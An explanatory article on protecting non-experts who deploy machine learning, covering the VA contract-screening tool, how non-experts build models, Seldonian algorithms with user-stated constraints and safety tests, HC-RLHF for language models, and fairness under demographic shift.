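# Making machine learning safe for non-experts who deploy it: constraints, defaults and automatic checks

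## Who uses machine learning without training in it, and what goes wrong

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result, called a model, then classifies, predicts or generates something for new cases. Building a model used to take specialist knowledge. Free code libraries, cloud services and chatbots have made that knowledge much less necessary, and people with no training in the field now use models in clinics, government offices, schools and small firms. Researchers and software companies have devised ways to protect these users and the people their systems affect: limits that the user states before training a model, automatic checks, cautious default settings, monitoring, filters and permissions. How much each of these helps depends on how much the user has to understand for it to work.

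In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia went to work at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. He came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has 76,000. As ProPublica reported that June, Lavingia had nearly 15 years of experience in software and business, but no formal training in AI and no background in health care. He finished the first version of a tool to screen the contracts on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

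Lavingia's script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI language model. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. On the second, it classified the contract as "munchable" or not, mostly by whether the work directly supported patient care. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could cancel.

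ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions to the model and reviewed them with outside experts. The model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands and the correct figures were available in public databases. It had marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable". Another contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The first pass returned "not found" in every field for that contract, and the second pass flagged it anyway. Lavingia and his colleagues had revised the instructions as they went, but the only clarifications that ProPublica could connect to past errors dealt with the tool flagging too few contracts.

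How much damage this did is unclear. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, but could not tell what part the flag had played. The VA said its staff review every decision several times. Lavingia said that VA employees had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told the reporters. The protection therefore depended on human review, and there is some reason to doubt how thorough it was. VA employees recalled that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters.

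In another case, DOGE cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one of these grants would have paid for a heating and cooling system. ChatGPT had flagged the grant as related to diversity, equity and inclusion. In a ruling quoted by the Miami Herald, the judge saw "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons, and held the government responsible for the output.

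Lavingia is an example of a *non-expert*, a person without formal training in machine learning who builds, adapts or deploys a learned model for a practical purpose. A non-expert can still be a professional programmer, as he was. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts a model to use, here DOGE and the VA. Deployers usually have little contact with the *designer*, who devised the learning algorithm, or with the supplier of the finished model, here OpenAI. The court left responsibility with the deployer, who often knows least about how the model works.

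### The basic concepts, in one small example

Suppose a clinic manager has records of 2,000 minor operations, 100 of which led to an infected wound. The manager wants a model that flags patients at risk so a nurse can phone them. Each record holds the patient's age, the type of operation, a few other facts and whether an infection followed. The manager gives 1,600 of the records, the *training data*, to a learning program, which searches for a rule that predicts infection from the other facts. The remaining 400, which include 20 infections, are the *test data*. The manager keeps these from the learning program, then runs the finished model on them and compares its predictions with what happened.

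Keeping back the other 400 records makes it possible to detect *overfitting*. A flexible program can score perfectly on its training data by memorising details, such as that a 61-year-old who had a mole removed on a Tuesday got an infection. Those details are useless for predicting what will happen to the next patient. This problem can't be seen from the perfect training score, but a poor score on the 400 records reveals it.

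A model can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a healthy patient whom it flags, and costs the nurse a needless call. A *false negative* is an infection that it misses. *Accuracy*, the share of all predictions that are right, lumps these together, and where one outcome is rare this goes badly wrong. Here are three possible models on the clinic's test data:

| Model | Infections caught (of 20) | Healthy patients flagged (of 380) | Accuracy |
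|---|---|---|---|
| A: flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| B: flags 20 patients | 10 | 10 | 95% |
| C: flags 54 patients | 16 | 38 | 89.5% |

Model A is right about all 380 healthy patients, which makes 95%, and it is useless. Model B has exactly the same accuracy and finds half the infections. Model C finds four infections in five and comes last. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of positive cases, then

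accuracy = *p* × (share of positives caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of negatives left alone).

With *p* at 0.05, catching infections can change accuracy by at most five percentage points. Which model is best depends on how bad a missed infection is compared with a needless call. Model C catches 16 more infections than A but makes 38 more needless calls, so it is the better choice if a missed infection is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless call. Against B, the break-even ratio is about 4.7. The clinic manager can judge that ratio without knowing any machine learning, but the learning program doesn't have it unless someone enters it.

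A model can do well on held-back test data and still fail in real use. Suppose the records include a column for antibiotics, which the clinic prescribes after a doctor has diagnosed an infection. The program will find that antibiotics "predict" infection almost perfectly, and the model will also do very well on the test data, because they contain the same column. But on the day of the operation, when the clinic needs the prediction, the column is still empty. This problem, called *leakage*, occurs when the training or test data contain information that will be missing in real use and that makes the model look better than it is.

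*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model is later used on. If the clinic takes over a retiring colleague's patients, and they are older and more often diabetic, the model's test result on last year's patients is little evidence of how well it will work for the new ones, even if the software hasn't changed.

A *default* is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. By default, many programs turn a predicted probability into a yes if it is above 50% and a no if it is below. A patient with a 30% risk of infection then counts as a no, even though that risk is six times the clinic's average. A decent model can end up behaving like model A because nobody knew the 50% threshold could be changed.

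### How non-experts build models in practice

For a long time, few researchers studied whether real non-experts fall into these traps. Most earlier work gave crowd workers preset tasks in a laboratory. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues instead studied people who were building models for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence.

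The researchers interviewed 14 non-experts who used one of four commercial services: a model-building tool, a framework for chatbots and two consulting services. Four of the 14 were software engineers. The others included project managers, human-resources managers, an artist, a botanist and a clinical researcher. Some had hired consultants trained in machine learning, mathematics or statistics, so the researchers also interviewed 10 of these consultants and sat in on two client meetings. They collected 98 more accounts from non-experts through an online survey that mainly asked for a detailed description of one recent project. The consultants' answers make the study more useful than an ordinary survey of beginners because they show what trained people do at the same points in the same kind of work.

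Most of the non-experts began with a dataset they happened to have and no clear goal. They thought of a learning algorithm as a box that takes inputs and returns predictions and a score, and they adjusted things until the score was good enough. All but one of the 98 survey respondents could program. Many non-experts adapted a working script from the internet to their own problem without knowing why it was written that way. Nearly half of the survey respondents tried only one algorithm, and another 10% tried every one they could think of or used whatever the system recommended.

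Almost all participants judged a model by its percentage accuracy, and most considered the job done once that was high enough. Yang and colleagues recorded several cases of people deploying a model because its accuracy "looked good", unaware of likely problems such as bias and overfitting. Model A from the clinic would have passed this test. No participant mentioned overfitting or how a model would perform on unseen data.

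When a model did badly, the only remedy most participants knew was to add more data. Nobody in the interviews or the survey had ever removed or simplified a feature (an input the model uses to make predictions, such as a patient's age). They started with every feature and record they had, added more when progress stalled, and then moved to a more complex model. Some finally tried deep learning, the family of large layered models behind most recent AI. More data can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't fix leakage, and adding features can introduce more leakage.

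Despite this, every non-expert in the interviews was sure that the models were valid, regardless of their own experience or how opaque the model was, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants thought that a client's trust depended on how closely the client had been involved in building the model, so they presented each new version and kept the algorithm explainable even when that reduced performance. If they were right, a more engaging tool could raise trust without improving the model.

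The consultants worked quite differently. They spent up to two months settling what to predict, tried simpler analysis first, and asked whether a person could make the distinction they wanted the model to make. They started with a basic model and changed one component at a time, so they knew why when something broke. Almost all of them put "checkpoints" and "gates" into the process; one would not train a model if, for example, too many values were missing from the data. They went over each step with people who knew the subject. After deployment they watched the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks. Much of this is routine, and software could probably do parts of it for someone who has no consultant, such as counting missing values or comparing this week's data with last month's.

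The non-experts' way of working was often good enough. One developer trained a model to recognise noises in his house, such as the ding of the microwave. It worked only in that house, but he didn't need it to work anywhere else. Fitting a model too closely to one home was harmless in his case, though the same habits would put patients at risk in a clinic. The non-experts also knew their subject. When they worked with a consultant, they were the ones who caught senseless handling of the data and named the features that mattered. Yang and colleagues drew on this knowledge for a tool design in which users pick test cases by hand before training starts.

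The study provides less evidence about office workers who cannot program, because most participants in the interviews and survey were trained software engineers. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, two Reddit boards for hobbyists, and mailing lists at a large technology company and two universities, so the sample favours people interested enough in machine learning to read about it. They did not test anyone's model, so the study gives no failure rate. Participants who did not mention overfitting in answer to an open question may still have heard of it, although the deployed models suggest that many had not.

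The 2018 study also predates the language models that Lavingia used. The people in the study had to collect examples before they could have a model, so they at least had something to test it on. A language model comes already trained, so a deployer can write instructions and process contracts the same day without assembling a set of cases with known answers. Public databases already held the correct contract values, and checking fifty contracts against them would very probably have exposed the $34 million error.

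Judging by two user studies from 2026, newer research has not filled the gap. *CUVE* (2026) tested a visual tool for building classifiers on 16 people, some with practical experience and some without, in single sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) studied a no-code tool with 18 people, most of them students, with an average age of about 25. Studies of this kind can compare interfaces, but they cannot show what a clinic manager does with a model six months after installing it.

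### How many people are in this position

Available figures give only a loose upper bound on how many non-experts deploy models, because they count firms and workers that use AI, including people who use a chatbot only to polish emails.

The share of U.S. businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed additional questions in the same survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. It found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes where the firm had not formally adopted AI. A firm that does not know its workers use a model will not configure the model's settings or monitor its output.

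Firms may underreport such use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that report using AI with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. In the Census data, firms where workers use AI account for 41% of employment. If both numbers were exact, nearly everyone in those firms would have to use AI, which is hard to believe. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but whoever answers for a firm probably misses some of what its staff do.

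The share of EU companies using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) cites Eurostat data in which businesses report lack of technical expertise as one of the main barriers. The data on barriers leave out less cautious firms that lack the expertise but use AI anyway.

Many deployers build little themselves. Of the EU firms that used AI in 2021, 53% had bought ready-made commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). Practice is more mixed for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or changing files. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), 47% of organisations combined bought agents with parts of their own, 21% used only bought agents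 and 20% built their own. Anthropic sells models that such agents run on, so its sample may over-represent keen adopters.

The consultancy BCG (2026) found that 74% of frontline employees use AI regularly, while 36% of its respondents felt they had received sufficient training. A survey of 1,000 workers, which the World Health Organization summarised in *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* (2026), found that 46% were teaching themselves and 33% had access to training from their employer. Each survey is weak evidence on its own, but both suggest that most people go without training, even though "training" in such surveys may mean only an afternoon on how to write instructions for a chatbot.

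Protections for these people can act in four places. A designer can build limits into the learning algorithm, which moves part of the burden from the user to the designer. Software can check the data and code for problems such as leakage or misuse of a cloud service. The maker of a tool can choose default settings that are safe to leave unchanged. People or programs can monitor the running system and block its outputs or actions when something goes wrong.

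## Constraints on behaviour that the user states before training

Most learning programs give users no simple way to enter a judgement such as the clinic manager's view of how bad a missed infection is. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, November 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues traced this to the way researchers design learning algorithms. They proposed algorithms that let the user state, before training, what the model must not do. Such an algorithm returns no model unless held-back data give strong enough evidence that the model complies.

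They called these algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), describes intended users such as a child with a LEGO Mindstorms kit, a businessperson fitting a line to data in Excel, and a scientist outside computing. In *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst web page for general readers, the researchers write that when a system misbehaves, designers should ask how a different algorithm would have let the user avoid the harm, rather than "what did the user do wrong".

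### Why ordinary algorithms leave safety to the user

The designer of an ordinary learning algorithm chooses a set of possible models, called the *feasible set*, and an *objective*, which is a score such as accuracy. The algorithm then searches the set for the model with the best score on the data. A user who wants to rule out some kind of behaviour has to change the set or the score.

Changing the feasible set means removing the bad models in advance, so the user must know which ones are bad. But nobody can tell from the weights of a neural network that controls a robot whether the robot will hurt someone.

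Changing the objective usually means adding a penalty, so that the algorithm minimises

error + λ × harm.

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the algorithm should give up to avoid one unit of harm. To show how hard λ is to choose, Thomas and colleagues simulated 1,000 job applicants from two equally large groups, A and B. They used ordinary linear regression to predict each applicant's aptitude from a score for résumé quality. Aptitude averaged +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the résumé score was aptitude plus random noise. Because of the noise, the most accurate prediction is two-thirds of the résumé score, which pulls predictions towards zero. On average, they are a third of a point too low for group A and too high for group B, a gap of 0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3.

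This gap comes from minimising the error, which is what the algorithm is designed to do. A user who noticed the gap would probably look elsewhere for the cause, but neither group was a minority, the records contained no bias, a straight line was the right shape for the data, and the algorithm was not given applicants' group membership. More data, the only remedy most of the non-experts in Yang and colleagues' study knew, would not have helped, because the gap stays at 0.67 even with infinite data.

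A penalty shrinks the gap, and a λ of about 4.9 brought it down to 0.1 on average. But Thomas and colleagues could find that value only because they had invented the population and could draw 1,000 fresh training sets from it for each λ they tried. A real user has only one data set, so can't find λ this way. Even a well-chosen λ limits the gap only on average, and with small data sets the penalised models often had a gap well above 0.1.

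The researchers instead propose a limit in the unit of the harm itself, such as "the gap may be at most 0.1 points". A personnel manager can have a sensible opinion about that number without knowing what λ is, which is the most convincing part of their argument. The user still has to decide which harm to measure and how. That can be difficult too, but it is at least a question about hiring rather than optimisation.

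### The guarantee

A *behavioural constraint* is the user's statement of what the trained model must not do, written as a measurable quantity *g* that must be at most zero. The designer of a Seldonian algorithm has to make sure that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here *D* is all the data the user supplies, *a* is the learning algorithm, and *a(D)* is the model the algorithm produces from those data. The function *g* assigns each model a number, which is above zero if the model breaks the user's limit, and δ (delta) is the largest probability of a violation that the user accepts.

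Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into those that need an answer today and those that can wait. The harmful error is to put an urgent message in the "can wait" pile, and the manager will tolerate this for at most 10% of urgent messages. Then

g(model) = (share of urgent messages in the wrong pile) − 0.10.

The manager also sets δ to 0.05, which means the clinic accepts a 5% chance of ending up with a model that breaks the limit by getting more than 10% of urgent messages wrong.

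The probability is over the data rather than the model because a finished model has a definite error rate, known or not, that is either above 10% or not. Chance determines which messages ended up in the clinic's records. If a great many clinics each drew their records from the same population and ran the same algorithm on them, at most about 5% would get a model that breaks the limit. A designer can prove such a guarantee before any clinic has supplied data, which is how the burden moves from the user to the designer.

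Clinics that get no model count as successes in this calculation. The 5% is therefore a share of all clinics, not just those that receive a model, and the difference can be large. If no possible model could meet the limit, up to 5% of clinics might still receive one, and all of those models would violate it. The formula therefore does not support a manager's natural conclusion that the model they received is 95% likely to meet the limit.

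### From data to a model, or to none

The regression and classification algorithms in the 2019 paper work in four steps:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts. The regression version uses 20% to choose a model and keeps 80% for testing it.
2. On the first part, it searches for a *candidate*: a model that performs well and that it predicts will pass the coming test. It can make this prediction because it has the formula for the test and the size of the second part. The version based on Student's t-test, a standard statistical method, doubles the margin of uncertainty at this stage, since a search through many models tends to turn up some that look good by luck.
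3. It runs the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper bound on *g*, a value that the true *g* exceeds with probability at most δ. This is the *safety test*.
4. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns *no solution found*.

The guarantee depends only on the safety test. Even if the search works badly and produces a terrible candidate, the chance of returning a violating model is still at most δ. This bound also holds if the candidate overfits, because the search never uses the second part of the data. Users don't need to know about overfitting, since the algorithm splits the data even if they forget to hold out test data or don't know why they should.

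"No solution found" is a harmless result when there is an existing method to fall back on. In the clinic, a nurse keeps reading all the messages. Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not be usable where someone must act and has no existing method. They also point out that an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the formula, so satisfying it does not show that an algorithm is useful.

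When the program finds no solution, its output also doesn't include the reason. There may be too little data, the limit may be too strict, or two constraints may contradict each other. A user might require both the average prediction and the average error to be similar for two groups, which is impossible for the simulated job applicants. Thomas and colleagues list explaining the result as an open problem. An expert could investigate, but for a non-expert it is easier to loosen the limit, or to rerun the program with different splits until something passes, than to collect another year of records. Rerunning the program in this way weakens the guarantee.

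### How much evidence the test needs

Suppose the clinic has held back 400 urgent messages and the candidate puts 24 of them, or 6%, in the wrong pile. That is well under the limit of 10%, but the safety test has to allow for chance, since another 400 messages might have given 4% or 9%.

One way to do so is *Hoeffding's inequality*. For any quantity between 0 and 1, and for independent observations, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

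observed average + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where *n* is the number of observations. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 800 gives 0.00374, and the square root of that is 0.061. The upper bound is 6% + 6.1% = 12.1%, so the algorithm returns no solution. The model may be perfectly good, but 400 messages are not enough to confirm it. If the observed rate stayed at 6%, the margin would have to shrink to four percentage points, and that takes 937 messages.

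A bound based on Student's t-test adds a smaller margin,

t × s / √n,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the observations and *t* is about 1.65 for this δ and *n*. For errors at a rate of 6%, *s* is √(0.06 × 0.94), or about 0.24. The margin is then 1.65 × 0.24 / 20, about 2 percentage points. The upper bound is 8%, and the same model passes on the same data.

| With 400 urgent messages and δ = 0.05 | Hoeffding | Student's t |
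|---|---|---|
| Upper bound when the model gets 24 wrong | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Result | no solution found | model returned |
| Most errors with which a model can pass | 15 | 31 |
| Chance that a model with a true rate just over 10% passes | under 0.01% | about 7.5% |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution, so it is usually far too cautious. The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem makes approximately true for averages of many independent observations. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such "reasonable but false assumptions" *quasi-Seldonian*. In the bottom row of the table, the approximation can let a violating model through about 7.5% of the time, although the manager asked for at most 5%. For plain yes-or-no errors, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution would let a model pass with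 up to 29 errors and still meet the 5% limit, so it is a better choice here than either bound.

A constraint takes more data to check when the cases it covers are rare. A limit on missed infections could use only the 20 infections in the clinic's test data. At *n* = 20, Hoeffding's margin is 27 percentage points, so even a model that caught all 20 would fail a 10% limit. To pass, a model would have to be tested on 150 held-back infections and miss none. At the clinic's infection rate, that would require about 3,000 held-back operations, but the clinic has records of only 2,000.

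The t-test goes wrong in the other direction. If the model misses none of the 20 infections, the observations don't vary, so *s* is zero, the upper bound is 0%, and the model passes. Yet a model that misses just over 10% of infections would catch all 20 by luck about 12% of the time, which is more than twice the risk the manager accepted. The output would not show this. Thomas and colleagues recognise that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and they ask researchers to state them clearly. This still leaves some of the burden on users, because a statement in the documentation helps only those who can tell that 20 infections are too few.

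In practice it is hard to do without the approximation. On the simulated job applicants, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-based version needed about 10,000. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of the quantity, and errors in predicted aptitude can have a much wider range than a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers suggest that tighter bounds could close part of this gap.

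### Experiments on grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on three problems. They wrote all the constraints themselves and did not observe any non-experts using the method, so the results are evidence about the algorithms but not about whether a clinic manager could use them.

They first used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters at university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. They then set a limit of 0.05 on this gap, with δ at 0.05, and ran three variants of their t-based algorithm. Each variant returned a model every time, with gaps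 of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. Overall error rose slightly.

A plain penalty also brought the gap down to 0.04 with λ at 1, but left it at 0.26 with λ at 0.1. So the older method could work for a user who happened to pick a good λ. The experiment is also a weaker test of the guarantee than the number of students suggests. For each student, the researchers trained on all the others, so any two of the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. This amounts to one success on one large data set and can't show how often the algorithm would fail across many.

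The next experiment did test that. The task was now to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature:

| Definition | What the researchers compared between men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to reach 3.0 | at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | 0.15 |
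| Equal opportunity | False negative rates | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

The researchers ran 250 trials for each definition of fairness at each training-set size. In each trial, they drew a new training set and checked the resulting model on a larger set of other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and size, whereas standard methods usually broke it. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, each produced unfair models under at least one definition.

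That comparison is somewhat lopsided. The Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds, and Fairness Constraints was made only for disparate impact, so the researchers used a substitute definition when testing them on the others. The more telling result is that both methods often returned unfair models from small training sets even under definitions they were built for. Both always returned a model, while the Seldonian versions often returned none when data were scarce. Thomas and colleagues note that Fairlearn could be a component of a Seldonian algorithm. Most of the protection seems to come from the test on held-back data and the option of returning no model, and a designer could add both to many existing methods.

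The tolerances were also loose enough that a model could pass with false negative rates of 10% for men and 30% for women. The researchers chose the tolerances for illustration, and stricter ones would require more data, because halving the margin in Hoeffding's inequality takes four times as many observations.

The third experiment was about type 1 diabetes. People with this condition inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. No patients took part. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for preclinical testing, and they ran their main experiment on one of its simulated adults. The dose before a meal followed a simple rule,

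dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR,

in which CF and CR are settings that someone has to tune for each person. The researchers assumed that a doctor had given a range for each setting. Every simulated day used a random pair of values from those ranges, and the algorithm then had to pick one of 27 narrower ranges that the researchers had fixed beforehand. It did not split the data. With so few candidates, it could test all of them on the same records by holding each test to a much stricter level, δ/28 instead of δ. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more of a problem than before, again with δ at 0.05. To write a constraint of this kind, a user has to recognise a bad day in the records but need not know which settings cause one.

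In 200 trials the algorithm never returned settings that made low blood sugar worse. It found new settings in some trials with about one month of data, and in all with five months. An otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint changed the settings every time, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse, even though its objective penalised that. After roughly 75 days of data, the unconstrained algorithm was also safe in about 95% of trials, so the constraint mattered most in the early weeks. Shorter runs of 32 trials on each of the simulator's ten adults gave similar results.

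Time spent with *high* blood sugar went up, which the constraint did not forbid. When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any of the 32 trials. They confirmed that this was correct, because none of the 27 ranges could meet that limit and still improve the objective. A constraint protects only against the harm the user specifies, and the user gets no warning about harms they have not thought of.

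The guarantee also does not cover data collection. The doctor's ranges included settings that cause frequent low blood sugar, and the simulated patient used settings drawn at random from those ranges for a month or more before the algorithm could recommend anything. The researchers do not propose either algorithm for clinical use as it stands.

### Software for applying the method

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents software that lets others apply the method. Its graphical browser interface helps the user build a constraint from blocks, its Engine trains and tests the model, and its Experiments library compares the result with that of ordinary methods. The work is divided realistically between a doctor or hiring manager, who says what is unsafe or unfair, and a software engineer, who builds the system and is typically no expert in machine learning either.

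In the interface, a limit on the difference between the shares of men and women who get a loan looks like this:

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

PR stands for *positive rate*, the share of people to whom the model gives a yes. The user can drag such pieces into place or start from one of five ready-made fairness constraints. The user then enters δ, which Hoag and colleagues misleadingly call the "confidence level", although a δ of 0.001 means 99.9% confidence. Someone who typed 0.95 to ask for 95% confidence would be accepting a 95% chance of a violation.

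The toolkit's worked example predicts house prices in two postal areas from invented data and requires similar accuracy in both. Ordinary linear regression broke the constraint in every trial, while the toolkit's models never broke it but were less accurate. The Engine returned no model until it had about 1,000 records. The Experiments library charts accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a model, and how often the model breaks the constraint. The second chart could help a user who gets "no solution found" without explanation, since it shows whether more data would probably produce a model.

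The project's website, UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists beginners among the intended users. So far the graphical interface only builds constraints, and training a model requires Python code. The project plans to let users do everything without programming in "future releases". The toolkit also can't train some popular kinds of model, such as random forests. The programmers in Yang and colleagues' study would manage the Python code, but many of them adapted tutorial scripts, and someone who does that with this toolkit could easily keep the tutorial's constraint and tolerance.

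The only users Hoag and colleagues mention are six groups of computer science graduate students at their own university, who gave them feedback. Their paper, the website and the 2019 paper report no deployment in a working organisation and no usability study with non-experts. The claim that the method makes things easier for non-experts therefore rests on the argument about λ and the design of the interface.

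### The same test for language models

Many non-experts now start from a language model that someone else has trained, often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added the Seldonian split and safety test to this training and called the result HC-RLHF.

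HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, which uses people's comparisons of responses to learn a *reward* score for helpfulness and a separate *cost* score for harm. Safe RLHF trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping the average cost under a limit, but doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. HC-RLHF tightens the limit during training by a margin for uncertainty, which makes the model more likely to pass the later safety test. For that test, it runs the model on prompts kept out of training and calculates a t-based upper bound on the average cost. It returns the model if the bound is within the original limit, and "no solution found" otherwise. If no solution is found, the deployer might go back to the original model.

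Chittepu and colleagues used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They first trained the models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, and learned the two scores from a dataset in which people had marked separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. The safety test used 4,000 prompts, with δ set to 0.1. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then compared answers to 100 new prompts. For the Llama model, it rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful than the Safe RLHF answer in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, but with so few prompts this difference could be due to chance.

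To check the guarantee, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts, and none of the 30 models broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result narrowly supports the guarantee. It is weak evidence that the safety test works, because every candidate passed and the experiment never checked whether the test would reject a bad model. In another comparison, with one run per limit, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest of five limits, while HC-RLHF met all five.

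As in the clinic, the guarantee assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, and people who want harmful answers can reword their requests. A more basic problem is that the limit is hard to interpret. It applies to the average cost, so many very mild answers can offset a few dangerous ones. The cost also comes from a learned model, which Chittepu and colleagues trained only on which of two answers was worse. Adding ten to every cost wouldn't change those comparisons, so they don't determine where zero lies, yet the main experiments use zero as the line between safe and unsafe. The stricter limits were −4, −7, −9 and −12. The original argument for Seldonian algorithms was that a user can understand "at most 0.1 points" but can't be expected to choose λ, and a deployer would find it no easier to choose between −4 and −9.

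## When the statistical guarantees hold and when they lapse

A safety test's guarantee assumes that the model will be used on cases from the same population as the held-back data. Distribution shift violates that assumption.

Take the clinic whose manager lets a model put at most 10% of urgent messages in the "can wait" pile. Suppose the model makes this mistake with 4% of urgent messages from patients under 70 (group A) and with 16% of those from older patients (group B). In the held-back data, one urgent message in six comes from group B, so the overall rate is

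(5/6) × 4% + (1/6) × 16% = 6%.

The clinic then takes over a retiring colleague's patients, and group B now sends 60% of the urgent messages:

0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 16% = 11.2%.

The model now breaks the limit, although nobody has changed the model. The 5% that the manager entered for δ doesn't cover this, because it covers only the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from the right population, and the clinic's sample now comes from the wrong population. Testing on more messages from the old patients would only make the manager more certain of the 6% figure for those patients.

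### Allowing for a different mix of people

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for this situation. The user names the groups and gives either the mix expected in use or a range for each group's share. The algorithm returns a model only if the evidence shows that the model would stay fair under every mix in the range. The same idea works for the clinic's limit. If the manager thinks group B might send anything from 10% to 60% of urgent messages, the worst case is 60%, and the model above should fail.

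Adjusting for the new mix takes more data because the result now depends heavily on the few held-back messages from group B. A simple way to imitate the new mix is to count each group B message 3.6 times (60% divided by one sixth) and each group A message 0.48 times. A single message can then add up to 3.6 to the total instead of 1, which makes Hoeffding's margin 3.6 times as wide. Restoring the margin to four percentage points would take 13 times as many messages, about 12,000 instead of 940. A calculation that treats the two groups as separate samples needs only about 2,200. If the clinic could collect its test messages in the new mix, 940 would be enough.

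Two other teams reran Giguere and colleagues' experiments, which used the Brazilian student records and a data set called Adult. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed the fairness guarantee, but not the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy once it has enough data. The original experiments used different kinds of classifier and search methods for Shifty and its rivals, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The runs took 80 hours, and Buchner and colleagues found that the code had little documentation and that some of its settings differed from the published ones.

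Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a new data set and another type of classifier. According to the notes published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that a larger training set stops Shifty from returning "no solution found". The guarantee therefore seems to hold, but it is unclear how often a user would get a model at all.

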